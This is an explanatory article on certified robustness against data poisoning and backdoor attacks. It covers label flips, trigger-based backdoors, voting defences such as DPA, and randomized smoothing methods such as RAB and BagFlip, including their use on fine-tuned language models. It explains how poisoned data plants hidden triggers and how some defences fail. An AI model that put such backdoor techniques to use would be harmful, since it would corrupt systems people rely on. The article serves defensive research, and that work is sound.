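# Certified robustness guarantees against backdoor and data poisoning attacks

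## What does a guarantee against poisoned training data promise?

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. It is a practical worry because developers gather much of their training data from strangers, through web pages, product reviews and user accounts. A certified defence is a method of training and prediction that comes with a proof that an attacker who makes no more than a stated number of changes to the training data cannot alter the prediction on a given input.

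Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise road signs from photographs, and an attacker can edit part of the training data. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker might change the label on some photographs of stop signs to "speed limit". With enough flipped labels, the model misclassifies stop signs in general, and somebody will probably notice. A backdoor attack is harder to spot. The attacker pastes a small yellow square, called the trigger, onto fifty of the stop signs and labels only those "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary signs correctly, so routine checks find nothing wrong, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

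Some poisoning attacks need neither a wrong label nor a trigger. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled images until the model represents them internally much as it represents one chosen test image. The trained model then misclassifies that test image. They call such attacks targeted, unlike untargeted attacks, which degrade the model across a wide range of inputs.

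### Why testing leaves a gap

The designers of most defences test them by running known attacks and reporting how many succeed. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so stopping known attacks does not show that a defence will stop a new one.

Defences are also often tested against rather old attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, and the newest of the five attacks that these papers used most often dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. When Abad and colleagues re-ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, only one kept the model accurate while reducing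 the attack's success rate to near zero. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or badly damaged the model's accuracy.

A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they fit the threat model, which defines what the attacker may change and by how much. It doesn't cover attacks outside the threat model. BANDS, a workshop on backdoors at the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference, listed certification methods with guarantees among the topics in its call for papers.

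### The certificate

Write A(D, x) for the label that a procedure A gives to input x after training on dataset D. A certificate of size r for x is a proof that

A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every dataset D′ within r changes of D.

A proof of this guarantee has to rely on the structure of the training procedure, because there are too many possible datasets D′ to try them all. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, in *BagFlip* (2022), put the number above 10³⁰ for a training set of only 1,000 examples and ten modifications.

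The definition compares whole training runs, so it applies to the training procedure rather than to one finished model, and the same data must always lead to the same result. For this reason, the defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020), which takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, sorts the examples and fixes the random seeds. Defences that estimate their votes by random sampling instead accept a small stated chance of error, which is 0.1% in the experiments in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). The value r is a lower bound, so a certificate of nine rules out every attack of nine changes or fewer, but the smallest attack that works might need ten changes or a thousand.

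Each test input gets its own certificate, and researchers summarise these as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates reach a given attack size. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, with certificates of 0, 2, 4, 4, 7, 9, 9, 12 and 20. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy with no poison present, is 90%. Its certified accuracy is 70% at an attack size of four and 50% at seven. Seven is the median certified robustness, the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. A certificate of 15 for the tenth image would not raise certified accuracy, because it would only guarantee that the model's wrong prediction stays the same.

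Accuracy under any single attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. As Levine and Feizi note, certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could poison the training data differently for each test image, up to the full limit each time. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all the images, and the changes that would alter the prediction for one image may not affect another.

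### Guarantees on average

Steinhardt and colleagues also used "certified", but for a different kind of guarantee: a bound on the average loss over test data, where loss is a numerical penalty for errors. In their setting, the attacker sees everything and can add at most εn poisoned points to n clean ones. The defender discards outliers and trains on the rest.

Their bound takes three steps. They replace the loss on test data with the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if the dataset is large enough for the two to agree. They add the loss on whatever poison survives the filter, and this can only raise the total, because losses are never negative. Then they treat the defender as having kept every clean point, which is reasonable if the filter's cuts to the clean data hardly affect the model. The result is

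M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p),

where D_c is the clean data, D_p the poison, F the set of points that pass the filter, θ the model and L the total training loss. An algorithm can bound M from above, and the same algorithm produces a candidate attack, which shows how much slack the bound has. Both of the "ifs" are assumptions, so the ceiling on test loss is approximate.

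For a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, the ceiling on test error was 7% when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data and the filter knew the true centre of each class. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with the same budget drove the error to 40%. Film reviews were even easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against a filter that knew the true centres.

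A 7% ceiling on errors doesn't specify which images may be misread, so an attacker who targets one particular stop sign may still succeed. A certificate for each input closes this gap without assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution, but it covers only the inputs for which somebody computes it.

### Counting the attacker's changes

Papers often measure attack size in different units. Levine and Feizi count the examples inserted into or removed from the training set, so altering one image counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. Rose and Oprea count replacements, and their attacker may alter examples but not insert or delete them, so altering one image counts as one change. Some defences cover only label flips and assume that the images can be trusted.

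| What the attacker does | Insertions and removals | Replacements | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one image | 1 | not covered | not covered |
| Removes one image | 1 | not covered | not covered |
| Alters one image, keeps its label | 2 | 1 | not covered |
| Changes one label | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A certificate for nine insertions and removals thus covers four replaced images, but a certificate for replacements, however large, does not cover even one insertion. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023) compared their new defence, which counts insertions and removals, with their earlier BagFlip, which counts replacements. So they required a certificate of 2R% to credit PECAN with surviving the modification of R% of the training set.

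The choice of unit can make results look very different. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi report a median certified robustness of nine for general poisoning and 392 for label flips. The larger number comes from a variant of their defence that learns from all the images without their labels, which is safe only if the attacker cannot change any of the images.

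Other papers measure attack size without counting examples. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the combined magnitude of the patterns that the attacker adds across the whole training set, √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²), where δᵢ is the pattern added to image i. Many faint patterns can therefore have the same attack size as a few strong ones.

### When the data in hand may already be poisoned

Papers usually compute certificates from a clean training set, but in practice a defender seldom knows whether their training set is clean. The definition still works because distance between datasets is symmetric. If the attacker made at most r changes to turn the clean set D into the poisoned set D′, then D is also within r changes of D′. If the defender trains on D′ and gets a label for x with a certificate of size r, then every training set within r changes of D′ would have led to the same label,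 including the unknown clean set D. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this in the PECAN paper for a defender who sees only poisoned data and an input that already carries a trigger.

The certificate does not show whether the prediction for x is correct, because the clean model could have been wrong about x. It also does not show whether an attack took place. The defender must assume a budget for the attacker independently of the certificate, for example that no more than four photographs in the collection can have come from a malicious contributor. Altering a photograph counts as one removal and one insertion, so a certificate for nine insertions and removals covers four altered photographs but not five.

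A defender with poisoned data may be unable to verify a prediction even when the attack could not have changed it. Suppose a model trained on the clean data would have had a prediction certified against nine changes, and the attacker makes six. The prediction stays the same, but the certificate computed from the poisoned data may be only three, which is too small to prove that the six changes had no effect. Published certified accuracy measures how well predictions withstand poisoning, and it can overstate how many of them a defender with poisoned data could verify.

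### Two promises about backdoors

With a backdoor the attacker also touches the test input. Let x be a clean photograph, t the trigger and x + t the photograph with the trigger on it. Two different promises go by the name of backdoor robustness:

- the weaker promise: A(D′, x + t) = A(D, x + t)
- the joint promise: A(D′, x + t) = A(D, x)

The weaker guarantee is that a model trained on poisoned data gives a triggered input the same label as a model trained on clean data would. With the joint guarantee, the poisoned model's label for the triggered input matches the clean model's label for the same input without the trigger.

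If the yellow square in the road sign example hides most of the lettering, a model trained on untouched photographs might well classify the covered stop sign as a speed limit, just as the poisoned model does. The weaker promise then holds because both models give the same label, but the joint promise fails because the clean model classifies the uncovered sign as a stop sign. The attacker did not need the poison, since altering the test input was enough to make a model trained on clean data err. This is an evasion attack, and the joint promise has to exclude it. Zhang and colleagues note in the PECAN paper that with zero poisoned examples, the joint promise reduces to robustness against evasion. Conversely, if the weaker promise holds and the trigger does not change the clean model's answer, then A(D′, x + t) = A(D, x + t) = A(D, x), which is the joint promise.

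Any ordinary poisoning certificate also gives the weaker promise, since x can be any input, including one with a trigger on it. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines certified defences against backdoors in this way. Weber and colleagues use a narrower version in RAB. They compare the poisoned dataset with one that has the trigger patterns removed but, in their equations, keeps the attacker's changed labels.

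The guarantee in BagFlip (2022) covers joint changes to training and test data, as do the certificates that Rose and Oprea derive in 2026. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) lists RAB among the works whose definition does not capture such joint changes.

This explains how DPA's theorem can be sound even though the PECAN paper (Zhang et al.) says that DPA cannot defend against backdoors and reports breaking it with two known attacks. If the certificate for a triggered input covers the poison, a wrong answer means that the clean model would have got the triggered input wrong too. Whether that counts as a failure of the defence depends on whether it was meant to guarantee only that poisoning won't change the prediction on a given input, or also that adding the trigger won't. A passenger in the car would presumably want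 the joint guarantee, which covers the poison and the trigger together.

The joint promise also needs a limit on the size of the trigger. An ordinary poisoning certificate has no such limit, because it applies to whatever input the model receives. Without one, the joint promise would be hopeless, since the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign. So far the limits have been tight. When Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip, the main experiments let the attacker change a single feature of each input, far less than a yellow square would change.

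## How does a vote among separately trained models limit what poison can do?

One poisoned example can in principle affect every prediction of a single model trained on the whole training set. DPA, the voting defence from Levine and Feizi, trains many small models and uses each example in only one of them. An attacker must then corrupt enough models to overturn the vote, and the defender can count how many that takes.

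### Splitting, training and voting

The defender first chooses k, the number of parts to divide the training data into. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to a part. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by k, and use the remainder as the part number. With k = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 312,467 goes into part 17.

The defender then trains one base model on each part. To keep training repeatable, the defender sorts the images and uses the part's number as the random seed. Using different seeds for different parts also makes the base models a little less likely to share mistakes. To classify a new input, the defender picks the class that the most base models predict, and breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower index.

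The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned the images to the parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one image at the front would push every later image into the next part, and all k models would change. With the hash, inserting or removing an image changes only one part. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the rule more generally in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The assignment may also use data that the defender knows to be clean, but never another item that the attacker could have altered.

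An attacker can predict a pixel sum and might use it to steer poison into a chosen part. This does not weaken the certificate, which already assumes that the poison lands wherever it does the most damage. Still, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) found that the pixel sum confused researchers on this point, and replaced it with a randomly weighted sum, which is harder to manipulate.

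### Deriving the certificate

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for some other class c′. One insertion or removal changes at most one base model. The worst it can do is turn a vote for c into a vote for c′, which narrows the gap by two. After r changes, c has at least n_c − r votes and c′ has at most n_c′ + r, so c is still ahead of every rival if r is no larger than

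⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋.

The term 1[c′ < c] is one if c′ has the lower index, and would therefore win a tie, and zero otherwise. The certificate is half the margin after this correction, rounded down.

Suppose that 250 base models classify a photograph, with 140 votes for "stop sign", 80 for "speed limit" and 30 for "yield". "Stop sign" leads by 60 votes, so the prediction is certified against 30 insertions or removals of training images. If 30 votes switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the count is 110 to 110, and "stop sign" wins the tie. If the tie-break favoured "speed limit", the certificate would be 29. Altering an image counts as two changes, since it may affect two different parts of the training data, so the certificate covers 15 altered images in the first case and 14 in the second.

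This argument applies to any kind of base model, as long as training is deterministic. It is this general because it makes the very pessimistic assumption that a single changed example can make a base model give any answer the attacker wants.

### How many parts?

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column counts insertions and removals.

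| Dataset | Parts (k) | Images per part | Base-model accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
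| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Even if all the base models agree, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so with 50 parts DPA can never certify a prediction against more than 25 changes. A larger k raises this limit but leaves each base model with less training data.

Splitting the training data into many small parts works well for handwritten digits because they are easy to learn. A base model trained on only 20 images is right about half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time because their wrong answers are spread over nine other digits. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are much harder to learn from a few examples. Going from 50 parts to 250 raises the maximum possible certified robustness fivefold, but the base models become so inaccurate that the winning class's typical lead shrinks and median certified robustness falls from nine to five. With 1,000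 parts, the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images before any attack, so there is no median to report.

The best k depends on the size of the attack, which the median doesn't show. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran DPA on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Against ten changes, 50 parts did slightly better than 250, with a certified accuracy of 46.4% against 44.3%. Against twenty changes, 250 parts did far better, with 34.0% against 19.4%. A defender therefore needs some idea of how large an attack to expect before choosing k.

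None of these settings gives much protection on CIFAR-10. Nine changes in a training set of 50,000 images is about one in 5,600.

### Sharing data that the attacker cannot touch

If the attacker can change only labels, each base model can learn from all the training images, as long as it uses labels only from its own part. The semi-supervised version of DPA works this way. Levine and Feizi first train one network on the unlabeled images to represent their visual features. They then train a small classifier for each part on top of this shared network.

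Because the images are trusted, the data can also be split better. Levine and Feizi sort the images and deal them out in turn, so the parts are equal in size. The attacker can change only labels, so the order stays fixed and a flipped label affects exactly one part. The scheme would not be safe if an attacker could insert an image, since that could shift all the later images into different parts.

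On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each base model has about 50 labels. An ordinary DPA base model is right 23% of the time, and a semi-supervised one 76%. Semi-supervised training raises the vote's clean accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0% and gives a median certificate of 392 label flips. With 50 parts the median is 25, the maximum possible for that number of parts, so the certificate is limited by the number of parts rather than by accuracy. The certificate reaches 176 flips on GTSRB with 400 parts and 645 on MNIST with 3,000.

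Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, in which each base model gets a single label, on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Before using any labels, they grouped the images into two clusters by similarity. Each of the 13,007 base models then assumed that images in the same cluster as its one labelled example shared its label. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified each of those correct predictions against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. Clustering had already separated nearly all the 1s from the 7s, so the labels were needed only to identify which digit each cluster contained.

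However, an attacker who can alter or add images can corrupt the shared network and so influence every vote at once. Trusting the images might be reasonable for a company that takes its own photographs and pays strangers to label them, but not for one that collects photographs from the web.

Gosch and colleagues faced a severe shortage of labels when they applied DPA to graphs, which are data about items and the links between them. Graph datasets often have few labels. On one of them, Cora-ML, splitting the labels into 80 parts cut accuracy from about 79% to 40%. With 281 parts, the average part had four labels for a task with seven classes. To compensate, they generate extra labels for each part. They first spread the part's few labels along the graph's links to neighbouring items, then train a model and add its most confident predictions as further labels. Because this process uses only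 the part's own labels and trusted data, a flipped label still affects only one vote.

A pre-trained model can also serve as the shared network. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. With only 100 examples per part, the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can guarantee. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor already in the pre-trained model would be copied into all 500 models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation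 Models* (2025) also uses a pre-trained model, whose representations of text help a classifier learn from a few labelled images. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 96% against three poisoned examples, well above DPA's.

### Finite Aggregation

Even without trusted data, a defender can get larger certificates from the same training set by letting the parts overlap. Finite Aggregation, a method from Wang and colleagues, splits the training set into k × d small buckets, then builds k × d training sets by copying each bucket into d of them. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 buckets and 1,600 base models. Each model learns from about a fiftieth of the data, as in DPA with 50 parts, and is about as accurate. A poisoned example reaches 32 models instead of one, but 32 votes out of 1,600 is the same share as one out of 50.

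The improvement comes from checking how those 32 models voted. DPA's certificate assumes that each change captures a model that voted for the winner. In Finite Aggregation, the attacker has to capture models in fixed bundles, and few bundles contain only models that voted for the winner. Capturing a model narrows the gap by two if it voted for the winner, by one if it voted for a third class, and by nothing if it already voted for the runner-up. If 16 models in a bundle of 32 voted for the winner, eight for the runner-up and eight for other classes, capturing the bundle narrows the gap by 40 votes, compared with 64 if all 32 had voted for the winner. The defender calculates this figure for every bucket, then adds the figures, largest first, until the total could close the gap.

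On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy at ten insertions or removals rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, which raised the median number of changes certified from nine to at least ten. At twenty changes, the gain was only half a point. The largest improvement that Wang and colleagues report is 4.8 points, on GTSRB. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the defender has to train 32 times as many models. Small values of d help little. With d = 5, certified accuracy at ten changes rose by 0.2 points.

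### Run-Off Election

In the road sign example, 30 of the 250 models voted for "yield", and DPA ignores how they scored the two leading classes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every base model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

Suppose 20 of the 30 "yield" models prefer "stop sign" to "speed limit". The second round ends 160 to 90, so an attacker who wants "speed limit" to win has to overcome a margin of 70 instead of 60. If "stop sign" wins ties, the prediction now survives 35 changes, up from 30.

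The proof is harder than DPA's because a two-round election gives the attacker more options. They could eliminate "stop sign" in the first round by raising two other classes above it. Or they could raise "yield" above "speed limit" in the first round, hoping that "yield" would do better against "stop sign" in the second. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the amount of poison each attack needs and take the smallest. In the example, both of these attacks need more poison than the direct attack if most of the "speed limit" models prefer "stop sign" to "yield".

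The run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, it raised certified accuracy at 40 insertions or removals from 19.0% to 23.2%. Finite Aggregation with d = 16 reached 22.0%, but training its models took about 47 hours on one graphics card, compared with three hours for the run-off. Combining the two methods gave 26.4%. The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy because it counts votes from models whose first-round predictions were wrong. On GTSRB with 100 parts, this left certified accuracy at five changes 0.07 points lower than with plain DPA.

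Rezaei and colleagues also report improvements of up to 27 points over earlier defences, but very little of that comes from the run-off. In the setting behind this figure (CIFAR-10, 50 parts, 20 changes), they trained 32 models on every part and averaged their scores before the vote. Averaging alone gave a certified accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation, and the run-off added 0.7 points. The averaging result is odd and worth replicating. Doubling the number of models per part from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy from 26.0% to 47.0%, but in the other settings where they doubled the number of models, it changed by less than a point.

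The run-off seems to help more when there are many possible answers. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 parts, trained a language model on each, and let the models vote on every token, or piece of a word, in a response. For the model Gemma2-2B, plain DPA certified the first token against nine changes to the data on 9.6% of prompts, and the run-off did so on 42.4%. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so more first-round votes probably go to losing candidates. Even with the run-off, the guarantee lasted an average of only 8.3 tokens into a response against one change and 0.8 against nine.

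### Relaxing the worst case

Under DPA's certificate, any change of answer counts as a success for the attacker. Defenders often care more about one particular harmful answer, which is harder to force. Suppose the attacker wants the vote among the 250 models to produce "no sign", which has no votes yet. Taking 31 votes from "stop sign" would not be enough, because "no sign" has to overtake "speed limit" as well. The smallest successful attack takes 67 votes from "stop sign" and seven from "speed limit", leaving them with 73 each and "no sign" with 74. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for tool use are based on this kind of count.

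The assumption that one change captures one vote also overestimates the attacker, at least for the attacks researchers have tried. Wang and Feizi put a black square on 32 of the 1.28 million training images in a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet and changed their labels. The backdoor worked on 70% of test images against a single model but only 23% against DPA with 16 parts, even though a vote among 16 models can never certify more than eight insertions and removals. With 384 poisoned images, the attack on DPA succeeded 97% of the time.

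In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use this slack to prove stronger guarantees against label flips. For each base model, they calculate or bound the number of flips needed to move its answer to each other class. They then search for the combination of changed votes that alters the overall result with the fewest flips. The k/2 ceiling no longer applies, because changing one vote may take dozens of flips. On CIFAR-10, ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, where the standard formula could not have certified more than five. Splitting the same data into 1,000 parts gave only 173. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they are not comparable with the 392 of semi-supervised DPA.

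The calculation is exact or nearly exact for idealised, infinitely wide networks, whose training reduces to a formula, but only approximate for real ones. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found an advantage in using few parts when they applied strong regularisation, a penalty during training that stops a model from fitting individual labels too closely. With very weak regularisation, more parts still helped.

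Their result least favorable to DPA is that a single model trained on all the data can have a stronger guarantee than an ensemble. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble of the same kind had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model could certify some images against as many as 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. Splitting the data makes the proof easy for any kind of base model, but it leaves each model with fewer clean labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

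## How can randomness certify a model against poison and hidden triggers?

Voting defences keep poison away from most of the base models, while randomized smoothing uses random noise to limit the poison's effect. Researchers first used smoothing to protect trained classifiers against altered test images. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small malicious change barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly.

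Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to training data. They treat training plus one prediction as a single function that takes the training images, their labels and the test image, and outputs one label. They add noise to the whole input, so the certificate covers poison and trigger together.

Their test used 100 black-and-white images of handwritten 1s and 7s. They changed each pixel and label with a probability of 10%, trained a small network on the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. Certified accuracy was 36% against an attacker who changes two pixels or labels in total, anywhere in the training data or the test image. A classifier that always answers "1" would do better, because it is right about half the time and no poison can affect it. The experiment showed that the proof works, but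 the defence was not yet useful.

### Flipping labels at random

If the attacker can change only labels, the defender needs to add noise only to labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label with probability q. For a task with two classes, let p be the probability that a model trained on the noisy labels gives the more likely answer. That answer survives r malicious flips if

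r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q))).

The formula requires p to be very close to one. Suppose a defender with q = 0.1 trains 10,000 models and all of them agree. At 99.9% confidence, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which is enough to certify a single flip.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the images, so flipping a label changes the sum by a known amount. The Chernoff bound then limits the probability of the less likely answer, and the defender doesn't need to train any noisy models. This gives a bound on p rather than its exact value, but there is no sampling error.

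The calculation can establish probabilities that are too small to establish by counting votes. On a task of telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images, flipping at most 23 labels could change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. It used q = 0.0001, so most random copies of the labels contained no flips. At that noise level, the formula above certifies 23 flips only if the less likely answer has a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

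On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues kept certified accuracy at 50% up to 175 label flips, while semi-supervised DPA did so up to 392. Both methods assume that nobody has tampered with the images.

### RAB: noise on the images

RAB, the defence from Weber and colleagues, adds noise to the training images and leaves the labels alone. It has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image. Repeat with fresh noise to get N noisy copies of the training set.
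2. Train one model on each copy.
3. Use a hash of each trained model's file as a random seed, and draw one fixed noise pattern from it. Add this pattern to every image that the model classifies.
4. Let the models vote. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the winning class and an upper bound p_B on that of the runner-up.

The third step is included because models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, this step raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80% for the smallest attacks. The pattern depends only on the trained model, so it counts as part of the model and the proof still holds.

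With δᵢ again the pattern added to image i, the prediction stays the same whenever

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The left side is how far the attacker has moved the training set, and the right side is the certified radius.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy training sets, one centred on the clean data and one on the poisoned data. If the attacker moves the centre by a distance Δ that is small compared with σ, the distributions overlap heavily. Training a model and making a prediction can be treated as a statistical test for telling the two distributions apart, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the performance of the best possible test. In the worst case, the winning class's probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Δ/σ), and the runner-up's rises from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B)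 + Δ/σ). The certified radius is the value of Δ at which these two probabilities are equal. Weber and colleagues prove that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

If σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 1.28. An attacker who alters 164 images by 0.1 each moves the training set by √164 × 0.1, which is just inside the radius. If the attacker alters images by 1 each, the certificate covers only one altered image, because altering two would move the training set by √2 ≈ 1.41. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes an image by 1. Turning a five-by-five-pixel square from black to white changes it by 5, so the certificate would not cover even one image with such a trigger.

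Weber and colleagues tested triggers of size 0.1. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a pre-trained model on 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images, and 200 copies on 1% of ImageNette. Among test images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary model, RAB certified the correct answer for 23–25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9–16% on ImageNette. Its predictions, certified or not, were correct for roughly 40% of these images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A filter that removes suspicious training examples but offers no guarantee did better on MNIST (57–64%) and worse on CIFAR-10 (27–31%). RAB lowered clean accuracy by at most about four points.

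Weber and colleagues can compute the vote exactly, without training any models, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples. This worked fairly well on tabular spam data, where certified accuracy on the attacked inputs was 33–42%, but on images it was below 2%.

RAB gives only the weaker of the two promises about backdoors, and it doesn't cover flipped labels.

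### Bagging

A defender can also randomize which examples each model trains on. Bagging, an old method for making classifiers more accurate, trains each base model on a random sample, or bag, of k training examples and takes a vote among the models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also certifies predictions against poisoning.

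Suppose an attacker replaces 60 of 60,000 training examples and each bag holds 100 examples, drawn with replacement. The chance that a bag contains no poison is (1 − 60/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The proof lets the attacker dictate the answer of every model with a poisoned bag, which is 9.5% of them. Moving all those votes from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by 19 points. A prediction is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than about 0.19 in vote share. In general, for r replaced examples out of n, the lead must exceed

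2 · (1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ).

An attacker who can only remove examples is weaker because they can take votes from the winner but cannot plant examples to give those votes to a rival. A lead of 0.095 is therefore enough against 60 removals.

DPA with 600 parts of 100 images each needs a lead of 0.20 to certify against 60 insertions or removals, almost the same as bagging needs against 60 replacements. But a replacement counts as two changes in DPA, so 60 replacements require a lead of 0.40. In bagging a replacement counts once, because the new example takes the old one's place in the draw.

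The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and capped at 0.1% the chance that any of their 10,000 test certificates is wrong. With that cap, even a unanimous vote shows only that the winner's true share is at least 98.2%. If each model trains on a bag of 100 examples drawn from 60,000, no certificate can then cover more than about 390 replaced examples.

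On MNIST, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% when the attacker could replace, insert or remove 100 examples in total. Larger bags give more accurate models but are more likely to contain poison, the same trade-off as in choosing the number of parts in DPA. The certificate is the largest possible for a defender who assumes nothing about the training method. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues improved certified accuracy considerably by building the base models on features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which they assumed to be clean.

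### Adding noise to the bags

Bagging treats a whole bag as compromised if it contains one poisoned example, even if the attacker has altered only a single pixel. BagFlip, the 2022 defence from Zhang and colleagues, draws a bag and then randomly flips features and labels in it, so that the random flips may mask a small alteration. It also flips features of the test input, which extends the guarantee to triggers.

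BagFlip measures alterations by counting changed features, so, as Rose and Oprea point out, it is no better than bagging against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. It also treats the label as one more feature with the same set of possible values. If pixels can only be black or white, it therefore cannot certify against changed labels when there are more than two classes.

The framework from Rose and Oprea removes both restrictions. The defender draws a bag, adds noise of almost any common kind to its images, optionally flips labels, and adds noise to the test image. To get the certificate, the defender computes how likely a bag is to contain zero, one, two or more poisoned examples. For each case, a formula bounds how far the poison can shift the noisy data, and the defender averages these bounds. The framework gives exactly the same certificates as BagFlip in the settings that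 BagFlip covers, and as bagging for replaced examples.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example can only move each of the 60 images by a distance of at most 1 and cannot change labels. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the attacker can change the answer from a bag with one poisoned image in at most 38% of cases, instead of potentially all of them. Averaged over all bags, the attacker controls 3.7% of the vote instead of 9.5%, and the lead needed falls from 0.19 to about 0.07.

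Protecting against a trigger requires a much larger lead, because every model has to classify the triggered image, while poison reaches about one bag in ten. If the attacker may also move the test image by 1, the same simple calculation requires a lead of about 0.79. The required lead is somewhat smaller with the finer measures that Rose and Oprea use.

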